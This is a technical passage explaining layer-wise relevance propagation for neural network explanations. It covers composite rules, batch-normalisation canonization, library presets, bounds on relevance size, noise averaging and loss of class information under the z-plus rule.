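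These reasons are plausible, but they don't determine where to switch from one rule to the next, and they come from experience with one kind of network. Samek and colleagues report that LRP-epsilon worked well on a convolutional network for classifying text. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, they suggest first trying the z-plus rule in every hidden layer, although they find it isn't selective enough on typical image classifiers. Measurements are needed to determine whether composites score better than a single rule.

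### The four steps and their cost

A composite needs no new procedure. The four steps from Montavon's programming guide stay the same, and only the weight function ρ and the stabiliser ε change from layer to layer. In pseudocode:

```
run the network once and store the activations a of every layer
R = output scores, with every class but the explained one set to 0
for each layer, from the top down:
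    z = layer with weights rho(w), applied to a, plus epsilon   # 1. forward pass
    s = R / z, held constant                                    # 2. division
    c = gradient of sum(z * s) with respect to a                # 3. backward pass
    R = a * c                                                   # 4. product
```

The third step gives the weighted sum of the s_k because z is linear in the activations. The program must hold s constant. Otherwise z_k s_k would equal R_k for any activations, and the gradient would be zero. If ε depends on z, the program must hold it constant too. A ReLU passes its relevance on unchanged, so it needs no steps of its own.

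An ordinary gradient takes one forward and one backward pass. This procedure adds a second forward pass through the modified layers, for a total of about three passes. The alpha-beta rule takes more because it has two denominators. The number of passes doesn't depend on the number of pixels, whereas occluding each pixel of a 224-by-224 image in turn would take 50,176 forward passes.

Users need not write the loop over layers themselves. *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) describes Zennit, a PyTorch library that attaches a function, called a hook, to each layer. The hooks replace each layer's gradient with the result of an LRP rule, so an ordinary request for the gradient returns relevances.

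### The castle

Montavon demonstrates the composite on VGG-16 with a photograph of a castle in a street. The network's highest logit is 11.029, for "castle", followed by 9.522 for "church" and 9.401 for "monastery". "Street sign" and "traffic light" are also among the top ten, at about 7.1. The code sets every score except the one for "castle" to zero and propagates the 11.029 back through the network.

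One configuration for VGG-16 uses LRP-gamma with γ = 0.25 up to layer 16, LRP-epsilon for layers 17 to 30 and LRP-0 above that. This numbering starts at zero and counts every ReLU and pooling operation as a layer. Of the 16 layers with weights, the three fully connected layers use LRP-0, the upper six convolutional layers use LRP-epsilon, the next six use LRP-gamma, and the first one has its own rule for pixels.

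In the layers with LRP-epsilon, ε is 0.25 times the root mean square of the layer's pre-activations, because the effect of a fixed ε would depend on the scale of the layer. A neuron whose pre-activation equals the root mean square passes on 80% of its relevance, and a neuron at a tenth of that level passes on 29%. The heatmap may therefore add up to much less than 11.029.

Montavon shows the relevance at four depths, summed over the channels at each position. It forms a coarse 7-by-7 grid just below the fully connected layers and becomes sharper further down. In the final heatmap, the outline of the castle is red. A traffic sign and a roof on the left are blue, which means they lowered the castle score. Applying the z-plus rule in every layer could not have produced these blue areas. This is a single image without a comparison, so it illustrates the composite but is not evidence for it.

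### Rules for the pixel layer

LRP-gamma increases positive weights because, when inputs come from a ReLU, only positive weights make positive contributions. Pixel values can be negative, so in the first layer a positive weight can make a negative contribution. Suppose a first-layer neuron sees two black pixels, coded as −1, with weights of 3 and −4. The contributions are −3 and 4, and the pre-activation is 1. With γ = 0.25, the first weight becomes 3.75, which amplifies the negative contribution. The denominator falls to 0.25, and the pixels' shares of the neuron's relevance become −15 and 16. At γ = 1/3 the denominator is zero, and beyond that both shares change sign.

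The z^B rule, where B stands for the box of permitted values, uses the lowest and highest values l_i and h_i that pixel i can take. It replaces the contribution of pixel i to neuron j by

q_ij = w_ij (x_i − l_i)  if w_ij is positive

q_ij = |w_ij| (h_i − x_i)  if w_ij is negative

and divides the neuron's relevance in proportion to these values:

R_i←j = (q_ij / Σ_i q_ij) R_j

The rule multiplies each positive weight by the pixel's distance from its minimum value, and the absolute value of each negative weight by the pixel's distance from its maximum. Neither product can be negative, so the terms in the denominator cannot cancel. In deep Taylor decomposition, this corresponds to searching for a root by darkening pixels with positive weights and brightening those with negative weights. The search keeps every pixel within its allowed range, so any root it finds is a possible image.

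Two other rules do not use the pixel values. The squared-weight rule (w²) is derived from the nearest root. The flat rule splits relevance equally among the inputs, and Samek and colleagues recommend it for showing which region a neuron receives input from rather than which features in that region contributed. The table gives the shares for the two black pixels.

| Rule | Weight 3 | Weight −4 |
|---|---|---|
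| LRP-0 | −3 | 4 |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 0.25 | −15 | 16 |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 1 | 3 | −2 |
| z^B, from −1 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| w² | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| flat | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The z^B rule needs the bounds that apply after preprocessing. For VGG-16, Montavon subtracts the average colour and divides by the standard deviation, so the red channel runs from about −2.12 to 2.25. A value of zero then means average red, and LRP-0 would give it no relevance whatever its weight. Bounds that are too wide also do some harm, because as they widen, the distances to them become nearly equal for all pixels and the relevance shares depend increasingly on the size of the weights alone.

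### The digits

Montavon's other example uses the z^B rule on handwritten digits, with black coded as −1 and white as 1. The network is fully connected, with 784 pixels, hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, and 10 outputs. It misclassifies 1.6% of digits. For an image of a 2, the score for the correct class is 49.1, and the next highest is 8.9, for a 3.

The guide's text describes LRP-0 for the top layer, LRP-epsilon for the layer below and LRP-gamma with γ = 0.1 for the layer below that. Its code applies LRP-epsilon to the output layer and LRP-gamma to the layer below, and never uses its LRP-0 setting, because the network has only three layers of weights and the lowest uses the z^B rule. The value of ε is 0.1 times the root mean square of the pre-activations over all twelve digits in the batch, so each digit's explanation also depends slightly on the other eleven.

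In most of the heatmaps, the digit and some parts of the background are red. Two red bars next to the 3 mark where extra strokes would turn it into an 8. A red bar above the 4 marks the gap that distinguishes it from a 9.

Under the z^B rule, empty background can receive relevance. At a black pixel, x_i equals l_i, so positive weights contribute nothing, while a negative weight contributes 2|w_ij|. The pixel therefore receives relevance from neurons that a white stroke at that position would have inhibited. Gradient times input would give these pixels no relevance if black were coded as 0, so part of the difference between the two methods' heatmaps comes from the treatment of the lowest layer.

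### Pooling and residual additions

For max-pooling, Samek and colleagues describe a winner-take-all scheme that gives all the relevance to the largest activation. Montavon instead treats max-pooling as average pooling in the backward pass. Average pooling is a linear layer with equal positive weights, so the usual rules apply to it. If a pooling neuron with a relevance of 8 covers activations of 4, 3, 1 and 0, winner-take-all assigns them 8, 0, 0 and 0, while the averaging version assigns them 4, 3, 1 and 0. Setting γ above zero doesn't change these values, because there are no negative contributions.

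Winner-take-all follows the network's computation more closely, since lowering the 3 to 2 would not affect the output. But if the two largest activations are nearly equal, a tiny change in the image can move all the relevance from one to the other. Averaging avoids this jump but gives relevance to activations the network discarded.

Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* uses the ordinary gradient for max-pooling, which assigns all the relevance to the largest input (winner-take-all). For average pooling, it divides relevance in proportion to the activations.

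Residual networks add a block's input to its output. One can treat this addition as a neuron with two inputs, each with a weight of 1. If the skip connection carries 3 and the block outputs −2, the sum is 1, and LRP-0 divides a relevance of 1 into 3 for the skip connection and −2 for the block.

Software can easily miss this step. Zennit attaches its rules to PyTorch modules, and a plus sign in the code is not a module. Without a rule, the ordinary gradient passes the full relevance to both branches, which doubles the total. ResNet-18 has eight such additions, so the total could grow by a factor of 2^8 = 256. Because every path from output to input crosses all eight, the heatmap looks the same as if each addition had split its relevance equally, but its values no longer add up to the logit. Zennit avoids the problem by temporarily replacing each addition with its own module. LXT, an LRP library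 for transformers, replaces the plus sign with a special function and can do so automatically, as described in *On-the-fly Modifications* in its documentation.

Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, divide relevance at an addition in proportion to the inputs' absolute values. For the inputs 3 and −2, this gives shares of 0.6 and 0.4. The terms in the denominator can't cancel, but the −2 input is credited with raising the sum even though it lowered it. Bach and colleagues used this formula as a counterexample to show how little conservation guarantees.

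### Batch normalisation and equivalent networks

Batch normalisation follows fixed parameters once training is over. For each channel it computes

y = g (x − μ) + t

where μ is the channel's average during training, t is a learned shift, and g is a learned scale divided by the channel's standard deviation. This is a linear layer with one input per neuron, so it seems natural to propagate relevance through it like any other. For LRP-gamma this can go badly wrong.

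Suppose a convolution has contributions of −3, −2 and 4, which add up to −1, and batch normalisation multiplies the result by −1. The ReLU then receives 1. Multiplying the weights by −1 and removing the normalisation gives contributions of 3, 2 and −4, as in the example neuron. With γ = 1 and a relevance of 1, the gamma rule gives messages of 1, 0.67 and −0.67. If the layers stay separate, the normalisation passes all its relevance to the convolution. The rule then amplifies the 4 to 8, the sum becomes 3, and the messages are −1, −0.67 and 2.67. Both versions compute the same function, but their messages have opposite signs. With γ = 0.25, the rule divides by zero in the separate version.

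LRP-0 gives 3, 2 and −4 in both cases. Sundararajan and colleagues call a method implementation invariant if it gives the same explanations for networks that compute the same function. Methods that use only the function's gradient have this property automatically. LRP-gamma, LRP-alpha-beta and the z-plus rule lack it because they depend on the signs of intermediate contributions, which can differ between networks that compute the same function.

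The usual remedy is to rewrite the network into a standard form before applying LRP, which researchers call canonization. *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposes merging each batch normalisation with the closest convolutional or fully connected layer. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, give formulas for each order of the layers. If the normalisation comes directly after a layer with weights w_j and bias b, the merged layer has

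new weights: g w_j

new bias: g (b − μ) + t

If it comes directly before the layer, each input has its own g_j, μ_j and t_j, and the merged layer has

new weights: g_j w_j

new bias: b + Σ_j w_j (t_j − g_j μ_j)

In networks that normalise after the ReLU, this second merger also helps LRP-gamma, because the merged layer receives the ReLU's output, which is never negative, instead of normalised values of either sign. But the formula fails at image borders if the convolution pads them with zeros. These zeros are added after the normalisation, so it doesn't shift them, and the correct bias at the border differs from the one in the interior.

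DenseNets, whose blocks pass their outputs to all later blocks, are harder. Each block applies batch normalisation, then a ReLU, then a convolution. The normalisation can't merge with the layers before it, because they also feed other blocks, and the ReLU separates it from the convolution after it. Pahde and colleagues therefore swap the normalisation and the ReLU. They replace the ReLU with a function that returns x if the normalised value would be positive, and otherwise returns θ = μ − t/g, the value that the normalisation maps to zero. (For negative g, their printed condition has −θ where the swap requires θ.) The normalisation is then next to the convolution and can merge with it.

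The swap preserves the network's output but can change how relevance is distributed. An inactive channel previously had an activation of zero and received no relevance. Its activation is now θ, so it can receive relevance even though a small change in it would not affect the output. If θ is negative, the next layer also has negative inputs, which LRP-gamma does not handle.

Pahde and colleagues measured the effect of canonization on images from 50 ImageNet classes. They blurred regions of each image in order of relevance and recorded the average drop in the class score, so higher values are better. The next table gives the results without and with canonization. The z-plus composite uses z-plus in the convolutional layers and LRP-epsilon in the fully connected ones.

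| Network | Excitation Backprop | Alpha-beta composite (α = 2, β = 1) | Z-plus composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.35 → 0.36 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.36 → 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.30 → 0.30 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.28 → 0.30 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.26 → 0.33 |

DenseNet-121 improved clearly despite the side effect of the swap, and its heatmaps became much less sensitive to small changes in the image. For VGG-16 and ResNet-18, the differences on this measure were small or absent, although the heatmaps concentrated slightly more on the labelled object. One combination got worse, and Pahde and colleagues conclude that the alpha-beta composite does not suit EfficientNets.

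The comparison depends on how relevance passes through batch normalisation in the original networks. Pahde and colleagues used Zennit, which keeps the ordinary gradient for any layer without a rule. If that applied here, relevance was multiplied at every normalisation by g, which does not represent a share of anything, and some of the improvement may come from removing this factor. Zennit's *Image Classification with VGG and ResNet* shows another option, which is to pass relevance through the normalisation unchanged. Testing this option would separate the effect of removing g from the rest of the improvement, but Pahde and colleagues do not include it.

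Pahde and colleagues describe the rewritten network as the canonical form of all models with the same function. Merging layers does not achieve that. For nonnegative inputs, the small network computes x_2 + min(x_1, x_2), and so does this one:

h_3 = ReLU(x_2)

h_4 = ReLU(x_2 − x_1)

y = 2 h_3 − h_4

Neither network has biases or normalisation to merge. At (2, 1), h_3 is 1 and h_4 is inactive, so x_2 receives the whole score of 2 for every γ. In the original network, LRP-gamma with γ = 1 in both layers gave 1.07 to x_1 and 0.93 to x_2. Canonization removes differences caused by how a programmer wrote a layer, but not those caused by which hidden neurons the network learned.

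### Software and preset composites

Zennit's building blocks are rules, composites that assign the rules, and canonizers that rewrite the network. Users can assign rules by layer type, by layer name, or by whether a layer comes first. Canonizers change the model itself while they are active, so any parameters saved during that time are the rewritten ones.

Zennit also includes preset composites. EpsilonGammaBox is the closest to Montavon's composite for the castle image, but not identical to it. EpsilonPlusFlat replaces LRP-gamma with z-plus and the z^B rule with the flat rule. The table compares them on VGG-16.

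| Part of VGG-16 | Montavon's code | EpsilonGammaBox | EpsilonPlusFlat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 fully connected layers | LRP-0 | LRP-epsilon, ε = 10⁻⁶ | LRP-epsilon, ε = 10⁻⁶ |
| Upper 6 convolutional layers | LRP-epsilon, ε = 0.25 × root mean square | LRP-gamma, γ = 0.25 | z-plus |
| Next 6 convolutional layers | LRP-gamma, γ = 0.25 | LRP-gamma, γ = 0.25 | z-plus |
| First convolutional layer | z^B | z^B | flat |
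| Max-pooling | as average pooling | winner-take-all | winner-take-all |

When ε is one millionth, LRP-epsilon gives almost the same result as LRP-0 unless the pre-activations are tiny. ε therefore doesn't noticeably suppress weak neurons in any layer of EpsilonGammaBox, which also uses LRP-gamma in twice as many layers as Montavon does. Someone who reports using "the LRP composite" without naming the settings could mean either version. Another preset, EpsilonAlpha2Beta1, uses the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 in the convolutional layers.

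Anders and colleagues compare Zennit with other packages. The LRP Toolbox covers many rules for the older Caffe framework, Matlab and Python. iNNvestigate works with TensorFlow and Keras, but adding custom rules or composites is difficult. Captum offers many attribution methods for PyTorch, but users must do much of the work of assigning rules to layer types themselves. For Julia, RelevancePropagation.jl's *Assigning LRP Rules to Layers* describes similar composites and also has a preset called EpsilonPlusFlat.

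Lee and Millan Arias consider Zennit the most flexible and up-to-date of these libraries, but object that every new architecture needs its own configuration. LXT, which builds on Zennit, needs a customised copy of each model it supports, such as Llama, Qwen or BERT. Their program, DynamicLRP, assigns rules to elementary operations such as additions and matrix products instead of to layers. PyTorch does not store the two terms of an addition, because the sum's derivatives don't depend on them, so the program postpones the division until it has recovered the values from further down. With rules for 47 operations, it covered 99.92% of the 31,465 operations in 15 architectures. DynamicLRP does not rewrite the network, so an explanation can still depend on how the programmer divided a computation into operations.

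## How large relevance scores can become

Whatever rules a composite assigns, LRP multiplies the score by one matrix per layer. The entry T_jk is the share of neuron k's relevance that goes to neuron j in the layer below, so

R_j = Σ_k T_jk R_k

*Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) expands the product of these matrices into a sum over paths from the inputs to the output. Each path contributes the score multiplied by all the shares along it. An input's relevance is the sum of the contributions from the paths that start there.

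In the small network at x = (2, 1), LRP-gamma with γ = 1 gives this matrix for the hidden layer:

| | From h_1 | From h_2 |
|---|---|---|
| To x_1 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| To x_2 | −0.33 | 0.33 |

The matrix of the output neuron has a single column, with −0.2 for h_1 and 1.2 for h_2. Multiplying the two matrices gives 0.53 for x_1 and 0.47 for x_2. Multiplying these values by the score of 2 gives the same relevances as before, 1.07 and 0.93.

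Every column adds up to 1, which is conservation in matrix form. According to *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026), most LRP rules meet this condition, including LRP-gamma. Without the requirement that α − β = 1, the columns of the alpha-beta rule all add up to α − β, so the total relevance changes by that factor in every layer. The columns of LRP-epsilon have different sums because each neuron loses a different share of its relevance.

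Backpropagation has the same structure, with the Jacobian of each layer (the matrix of its partial derivatives) in place of T. In a ReLU network, the entry J_jk is the weight w_jk if neuron k is active and 0 otherwise. For LRP-0 and an active neuron k, the two are related by

T_jk = a_j J_jk / a_k

Multiplying the matrices of successive layers cancels the activations in between, which again gives the equivalence with gradient times input. Relevances can therefore become large even though each column adds up to 1, since a column can contain shares such as 100 and −99.

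### A bound for ReLU networks

To limit the size of the relevances, one has to add up the absolute values in each column. Under LRP-gamma, the positive and negative shares of neuron k add up to α_k = 1 + β_k and −β_k, so in absolute value it passes on 1 + 2β_k times what it holds. An active neuron has N_k < P_k, so

β_k = N_k / ((1 + γ) P_k − N_k) < P_k / (γ P_k) = 1/γ

and the neuron passes on less than 1 + 2/γ times its relevance. For γ = 0.25, the limit is 9.

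The factors multiply from layer to layer. The table shows the largest possible sum of absolute relevances after ten layers, as a multiple of a positive score.

| Rule | Limit per layer | Limit after ten layers |
|---|---|---|
| z-plus | 1 | 1 |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 100 | 1.02 | 1.22 |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 10 | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 1 | 3 | 59,049 |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 0.25 | 9 | 3.5 billion |
| LRP-alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 3 | 59,049 |
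| LRP-0 | none | none |

Montavon's composite for the castle uses γ = 0.25 in six layers, so the factor can reach 9^6, or about 530,000. Zennit's EpsilonGammaBox uses the same γ in twelve layers of VGG-16, so the factor can reach about 280 billion. Setting γ = 2L keeps the sum below e (about 2.72) times the score through L layers, because (1 + 1/L)^L is less than e. For ten layers, γ would be 20, far above the usual value.

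LRP-epsilon has no such limit that holds for all activations. For example, if a neuron receives contributions of 100 and −99.9 and ε = 0.25, it passes about 286 and −285 times its relevance to the two inputs, although these sum to only 29% of its relevance. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) warns that numerical inconsistencies can occur in very deep models under both LRP-0 and LRP-epsilon, even though ε prevents division by zero.

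The bound of 1 + 2/γ is usually very loose. In the small network at (2, 1) with γ = 0.25, it allows a sum of 2 × 81 = 162. The absolute relevances of the four paths add up to only 4.42, because positive and negative contributions don't come close to cancelling at the output neuron or the hidden neurons. The paths through h_1 partly cancel those through h_2, which leaves relevances of 0.61 and 1.39 at the inputs, a sum of 2. Neurons whose contributions nearly cancel also have small activations, so they tend to receive little relevance unless the weights above them are large.

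However, one cannot improve the bound without assuming more about the network. In a tree-shaped network, each neuron feeds at most one other, so messages never meet and cancel. Suppose every neuron receives contributions of 1 and −0.99, with large weights making up for the small activations. With γ = 0.25, each layer then multiplies the sum of absolute relevance scores by 8.62, and this factor approaches 9 as the second contribution approaches −1.

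### From singular values to sums

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan examine the same matrices in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, presented at the CVPR conference in June 2026. They start with singular values. The largest singular value of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can multiply a vector's length, where length is the square root of the sum of the vector's squared entries.

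For a layer with R neurons that pass relevance down, Binder and colleagues prove that no singular value of the alpha-beta rule exceeds

√R · √((1 + β)² + β²)

with α = 1 + β. The proof takes one column at a time. Within each sign the shares are fractions that add up to 1, so their squares add up to at most 1, and the squared length of a column is at most (1 + β)² + β². Adding this up over R columns and taking the root gives the bound. For LRP-gamma, they derive a bound of √R in the limit of infinite γ, where the rule becomes z-plus.

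The factor √R makes these bounds too large to be useful. Even under z-plus, the factor is 64 for a layer of 4,096 neurons and 4,096 for two such layers. Binder and colleagues argue that the dependence on width is real, because √(R/S) is a singular value for any conserving rule, where S is the number of neurons in the layer below. Their calculation shows only that the largest singular value is at least √(R/S), but that is enough to support their argument.

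The problem is that the Euclidean length of a relevance vector can grow even when the total relevance stays the same. Suppose that R neurons each hold a relevance of 1/√R and all send it to the same input. The vector's length grows from 1 to √R, while the sum stays at √R. Sums of relevance do not depend on width in this way, so Binder and colleagues use them for their main theorems.

They start from a relevance of 1 at the output and track the positive and negative relevances separately. For the alpha-beta rule, after t layers:

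sum of positive relevances ≤ 2^(t−1) (1 + β)^t

sum of negative relevances ≥ −2^(t−1) β (1 + β)^(t−1)

The proof is by induction. Positive relevance in one layer can come from positive relevance in the layer above through a positive share, or from negative relevance there through a negative share. Binder and colleagues bound both sources by the same quantity and add them, which gives the factor of 2 per layer.

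This factor makes the bound much less accurate. Under z-plus there is no negative relevance, so the true sum is at most 1, but the theorem's bound after ten layers is 512. For β = 1, the two limits together give a bound of 786,432 on the absolute sum after ten layers, whereas raising α + β = 3 to the tenth power gives 59,049.

### The condition on gamma

The theorem for LRP-gamma needs a condition, because the denominator (1 + γ) P_k − N_k can be close to zero if a neuron's negative contributions outweigh its positive ones. This cannot happen at an active ReLU neuron as long as the bias stays in the denominator. It can happen if one leaves the bias out, or if a layer has no ReLU directly after it. Binder and colleagues therefore require, at every neuron with a positive contribution,

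N_k < √γ · P_k

The denominator is then at least (1 + γ − √γ) P_k. For γ = 100, the negative contributions may be up to ten times as large as the positive ones.

Under this condition, and with γ greater than 1, the positive relevances after t layers add up to at most 2^(t−1) b(γ)^t, and the negative ones cannot exceed that in magnitude. The factor b(γ) is the larger of two numbers:

b(γ) = max( 1/(√γ − 1), (1 + γ)/(1 + γ − √γ) )

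The theorem's bound is 1.67 for γ = 4, 1.40 for γ = 10 and 1.11 for γ = 100. It grows without limit as γ falls towards 1, and below 1 it is negative and so meaningless as a bound. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the customary γ = 0.25. The simpler bound of 1 + 2/γ does, but only at active ReLU neurons.

The factor of 2 is again avoidable. The condition limits β_k to √γ/(1 + γ − √γ), so a neuron passes on at most

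(1 + γ + √γ) / (1 + γ − √γ)

times its relevance in absolute value. For γ = 100, this is 1.22 per layer and 7.3 after ten layers. The published theorem allows about 1,450 for the positive relevances alone.

### Why the size of the weights drops out

None of these limits depends on the weights, whereas bounds on the gradient multiply the norms of all weight matrices. Doubling every weight that enters a neuron, along with the neuron's bias, doubles all its contributions as well as P_k and N_k, so the shares stay the same. But the derivative of the neuron's output doubles. In a ten-layer ReLU network without biases, doubling all the weights multiplies the gradient by 1,024 and leaves every LRP-gamma matrix unchanged.

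The score and any relevances that start from it also grow by a factor of 1,024. The bounds are independent of the weights only because they are multiples of the relevance assigned to the output, which Binder and colleagues set to 1.

Insensitivity to scale is not enough to guarantee a bound. The doubling also leaves the LRP-0 matrices unchanged, but they are unbounded because P_k − N_k can be arbitrarily small compared with P_k. The bound for LRP-gamma depends on both the division and the protection against cancellation. LRP-epsilon is sensitive to scale.

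### Averaging over altered copies

Binder and colleagues use the bounds to study averages of heatmaps. In *SmoothLRP*, Raulf, Däubener and colleagues (2021) proposed using LRP to explain many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and averaging the results. They took the idea from SmoothGrad, which does the same with gradients. The average estimates the expected relevance over the noise.

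At x = (1, 1), the small network is at the threshold of h_1. If we add a little noise to the input, LRP-0 gives about (0, 2) for half of the noisy copies and about (1, 1) for the other half, so the average approaches (0.5, 1.5), which happens to match the Shapley values at that point. The relevance of x_1 has a standard deviation of about 0.5 between copies, so the average over 50 copies is still uncertain by about 0.07. LRP-gamma with γ = 0.25 gave (0.97, 1.03) on one side of the threshold and (0.99, 1) on the other, so a few copies are enough. But the LRP-gamma average is near (1, 1), so averaging LRP-0 does not replace choosing another rule.

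Raulf and colleagues used 50 copies with a noise level of 0.05. On the castle photograph, they saw less noise in the heatmaps of every rule they tried, most visibly for LRP-0. On 300 ImageNet images, averaging a composite reduced background noise in almost all cases. However, the six people they surveyed tended to prefer the original heatmap where it showed more edges and details, which averaging often removes. Raulf and colleagues call the results preliminary.

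How much relevance varies between noisy copies of an image can also help detect altered images. Raulf and colleagues altered images imperceptibly to make VGG-16 misclassify them, and found that relevance varied more across noisy copies of these images than across noisy copies of ordinary ones. A threshold on this variance flagged 138 of 253 altered images. They restored the correct label for 44 of these by repeatedly painting white the 1,000 pixels whose relevance varied most. They used LRP-epsilon with ε = 10⁻⁹ in every layer, which is practically gradient times input, so the result provides little evidence about LRP-gamma.

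### How many copies are enough

Hoeffding's inequality connects the bounds to the number of copies. If a quantity always lies within a range of width r, the average of m independent samples differs from its expected value by t or more with a probability of at most

2 exp(−2 m t² / r²)

Keeping this probability below δ requires m ≥ r² ln(2/δ) / (2t²) copies, where r is the difference between the largest and smallest relevance a feature can have. A limit on relevance gives the value of r.

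For a ten-layer network with γ = 100 and an explanation that starts from 1, the theorem of Binder and colleagues gives a range of about 1,600. Keeping one feature's average within 0.1 of its expected value with 95% probability then requires 470 million copies. In a ReLU network, the limit of 1.02 per layer applies instead, so the range is 1.22 and 275 copies are enough. For γ = 0.25, even the ReLU bound gives an impractically large number of copies.

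Researchers typically average tens of copies, so the published guarantee is far too weak for planning an experiment. It does suggest that averages should settle faster under rules with tighter limits. To test this, Binder and colleagues averaged the heatmaps of m altered copies of an image, did the same with m other copies, and measured the distance between the two averages. They altered the copies with either random noise or changes in colour and brightness, and used m = 25, 50 and 100.

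On raw heatmaps, the distance for gradient times input was between 83 and 58,608 times the distance for the alpha-beta rules with β = 0 or 1. Much of this gap comes from a difference in units, because the gradient grows with the weights and an LRP explanation that starts from 1 does not. Scaling all heatmaps to the same length reduced the advantage to a factor between 2.4 and 8.2. This is still considerable because the error of an average falls with the square root of the number of copies, so a threefold advantage reduces the number of copies needed by about nine-tenths.

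### Lifted gamma

LRP-gamma with a fixed γ often failed this test, even when γ was 100 or 1,000. The networks included EfficientNet-V2-S and the transformer Swin-V2-Tiny, neither of which uses ReLUs. Their neurons can have relevance even when N_k is much larger than P_k, so the condition on γ can fail.

The conference version of the paper introduces lifted gamma, which raises γ at exactly those neurons:

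γ_k = max( γ, (N_k / P_k)² )

The program computes N_k / P_k as 1 − z_k / P_k, replacing P_k with a tiny positive number if a neuron has no positive contributions. Each neuron then meets the condition on γ, with equality where the program has raised γ. For P_k = 4, N_k = 5 and γ = 0.25, the ordinary denominator is zero. Lifting raises γ to 1.56 and the denominator to 5.25.

If the bias is included, N_k / P_k is below 1 at an active ReLU neuron, so lifting changes nothing there when γ is at least 1. When γ is 0.25, lifting takes effect once N_k exceeds half of P_k. For the example neuron with contributions 3, 2 and −4, lifting raises γ from 0.25 to 0.64, which changes the messages from 1.67, 1.11 and −1.78 to 1.17, 0.78 and −0.95.

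Lifted gamma also has a simple limit that holds for every starting value of γ. Write ρ for N_k / P_k. Since γ_k is at least ρ²,

β_k = ρ / (1 + γ_k − ρ) ≤ ρ / (1 + ρ² − ρ) ≤ 1

The last expression reaches 1 only at ρ = 1, so a neuron passes on at most 3 times its relevance in absolute value. This is the same limit as under the alpha-beta rule with β = 1. At γ = 0.25, it replaces the limit of 9 for ReLU networks.

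The next table shows the distance for gradient times input divided by the distance for each LRP rule, using 50 copies and heatmaps of equal length. Values above 1 mean that LRP was more stable. In each cell, the first number is for random noise and the second for changes in colour and brightness.

| Rule | EfficientNet-V2-S | ResNet-50 | Swin-V2-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| z-plus (β = 0) | 7.8 / 5.3 | 6.9 / 5.5 | 7.4 / 6.8 |
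| LRP-alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 3.0 / 4.3 | 3.0 / 3.9 | 3.2 / 2.8 |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 100 | 0.7 / 0.2 | 4.9 / 0.4 | 0.6 / 0.3 |
| Lifted gamma, γ = 100 | 3.8 / 1.3 | 6.9 / 5.3 | 9.2 / 4.6 |

With a fixed γ, LRP was less stable than gradient times input in five of the six cases. Lifting raised the ratio above 1 in all six, although the advantage for EfficientNet under colour changes was not statistically significant. For EfficientNet's raw heatmaps with random noise, the ratio rose from 0.1 to 713, which suggests that a minority of neurons with tiny denominators had dominated the result.

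The result also depends on the method used for comparison. On all three networks, the alpha-beta rule with β = 1 was less stable under random noise than the gradient alone, which does not multiply by the noisy input.

A method can also easily achieve stability by discarding information, since a heatmap that ignored the image would need only one copy. On ResNet-50, lifted gamma with γ = 100 scores almost the same as z-plus, as expected if the two produce nearly the same heatmaps. Binder and colleagues found lifted gamma more faithful than fixed gamma on the other two networks. But the bounds concern only the size of the matrix product, and its direction determines whether a heatmap still depends on the class.

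## Loss of class information when only positive contributions count

Under the z-plus rule, every entry of every layer's matrix is zero or positive. Sixt and colleagues argued in 2020 that this makes the heatmap nearly independent of the class being explained. A product of many non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of one fixed pattern. The choice of class can then change only the heatmap's scale and sign, and software usually rescales heatmaps for display. When Sixt and colleagues used the z-plus rule on VGG-16 to explain the classes "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for the same image, the two heatmaps were almost identical.

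### Two outputs of the small network

The small network's other output, y′ = h_1 + h_2, lets us compare two classes by hand. Near x = (2, 1), y equals 2x_2 and y′ equals 2x_1, so a small change in either input affects only one output.

Both contributions to y′ are positive, so h_1 receives 1 and h_2 receives 3 for every γ. Neuron h_2 passes 2 to x_1 and 1 to x_2, and only the division at h_1 depends on γ. The table compares the explanations of y and y′ by their cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

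| γ | Explanation of y | Explanation of y′ | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 2) | (4, 0) | 0 |
| 0.25 | (0.61, 1.39) | (3.67, 0.33) | 0.48 |
| 1 | (1.07, 0.93) | (3.33, 0.67) | 0.87 |
| ∞ | (1.33, 0.67) | (3, 1) | 0.99 |

Under z-plus, x_1 receives 67% of the score for y and 75% of the score for y′, although y does not respond to small changes in x_1. Under LRP-0, the two explanations do not overlap. The Shapley values are 0.5 and 1.5 for y, and 3.5 and 0.5 for y′. Their similarity is 0.45, close to the similarity between the two explanations at γ = 0.25. The explanation of y matches its Shapley values at about γ = 0.18, and the explanation of y′ does so at γ = 0.5.

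### The shrinking cone

Each column of a layer's matrix shows how one neuron divides a relevance of 1. In the hidden layer of the small network, z-plus gives (1, 0) for h_1 and (0.67, 0.33) for h_2. The explanation of any output is a combination of these two columns. If neither hidden neuron has negative relevance, the explanation must lie in the cone between the columns, which is 27 degrees wide. The explanation of y lies on the edge of the cone because h_2 receives all the relevance. The explanation of y′ lies 8 degrees inside. LRP-0 gives h_1 a relevance of −1 for y, so it subtracts the h_1 column, and the result can lie outside the cone.

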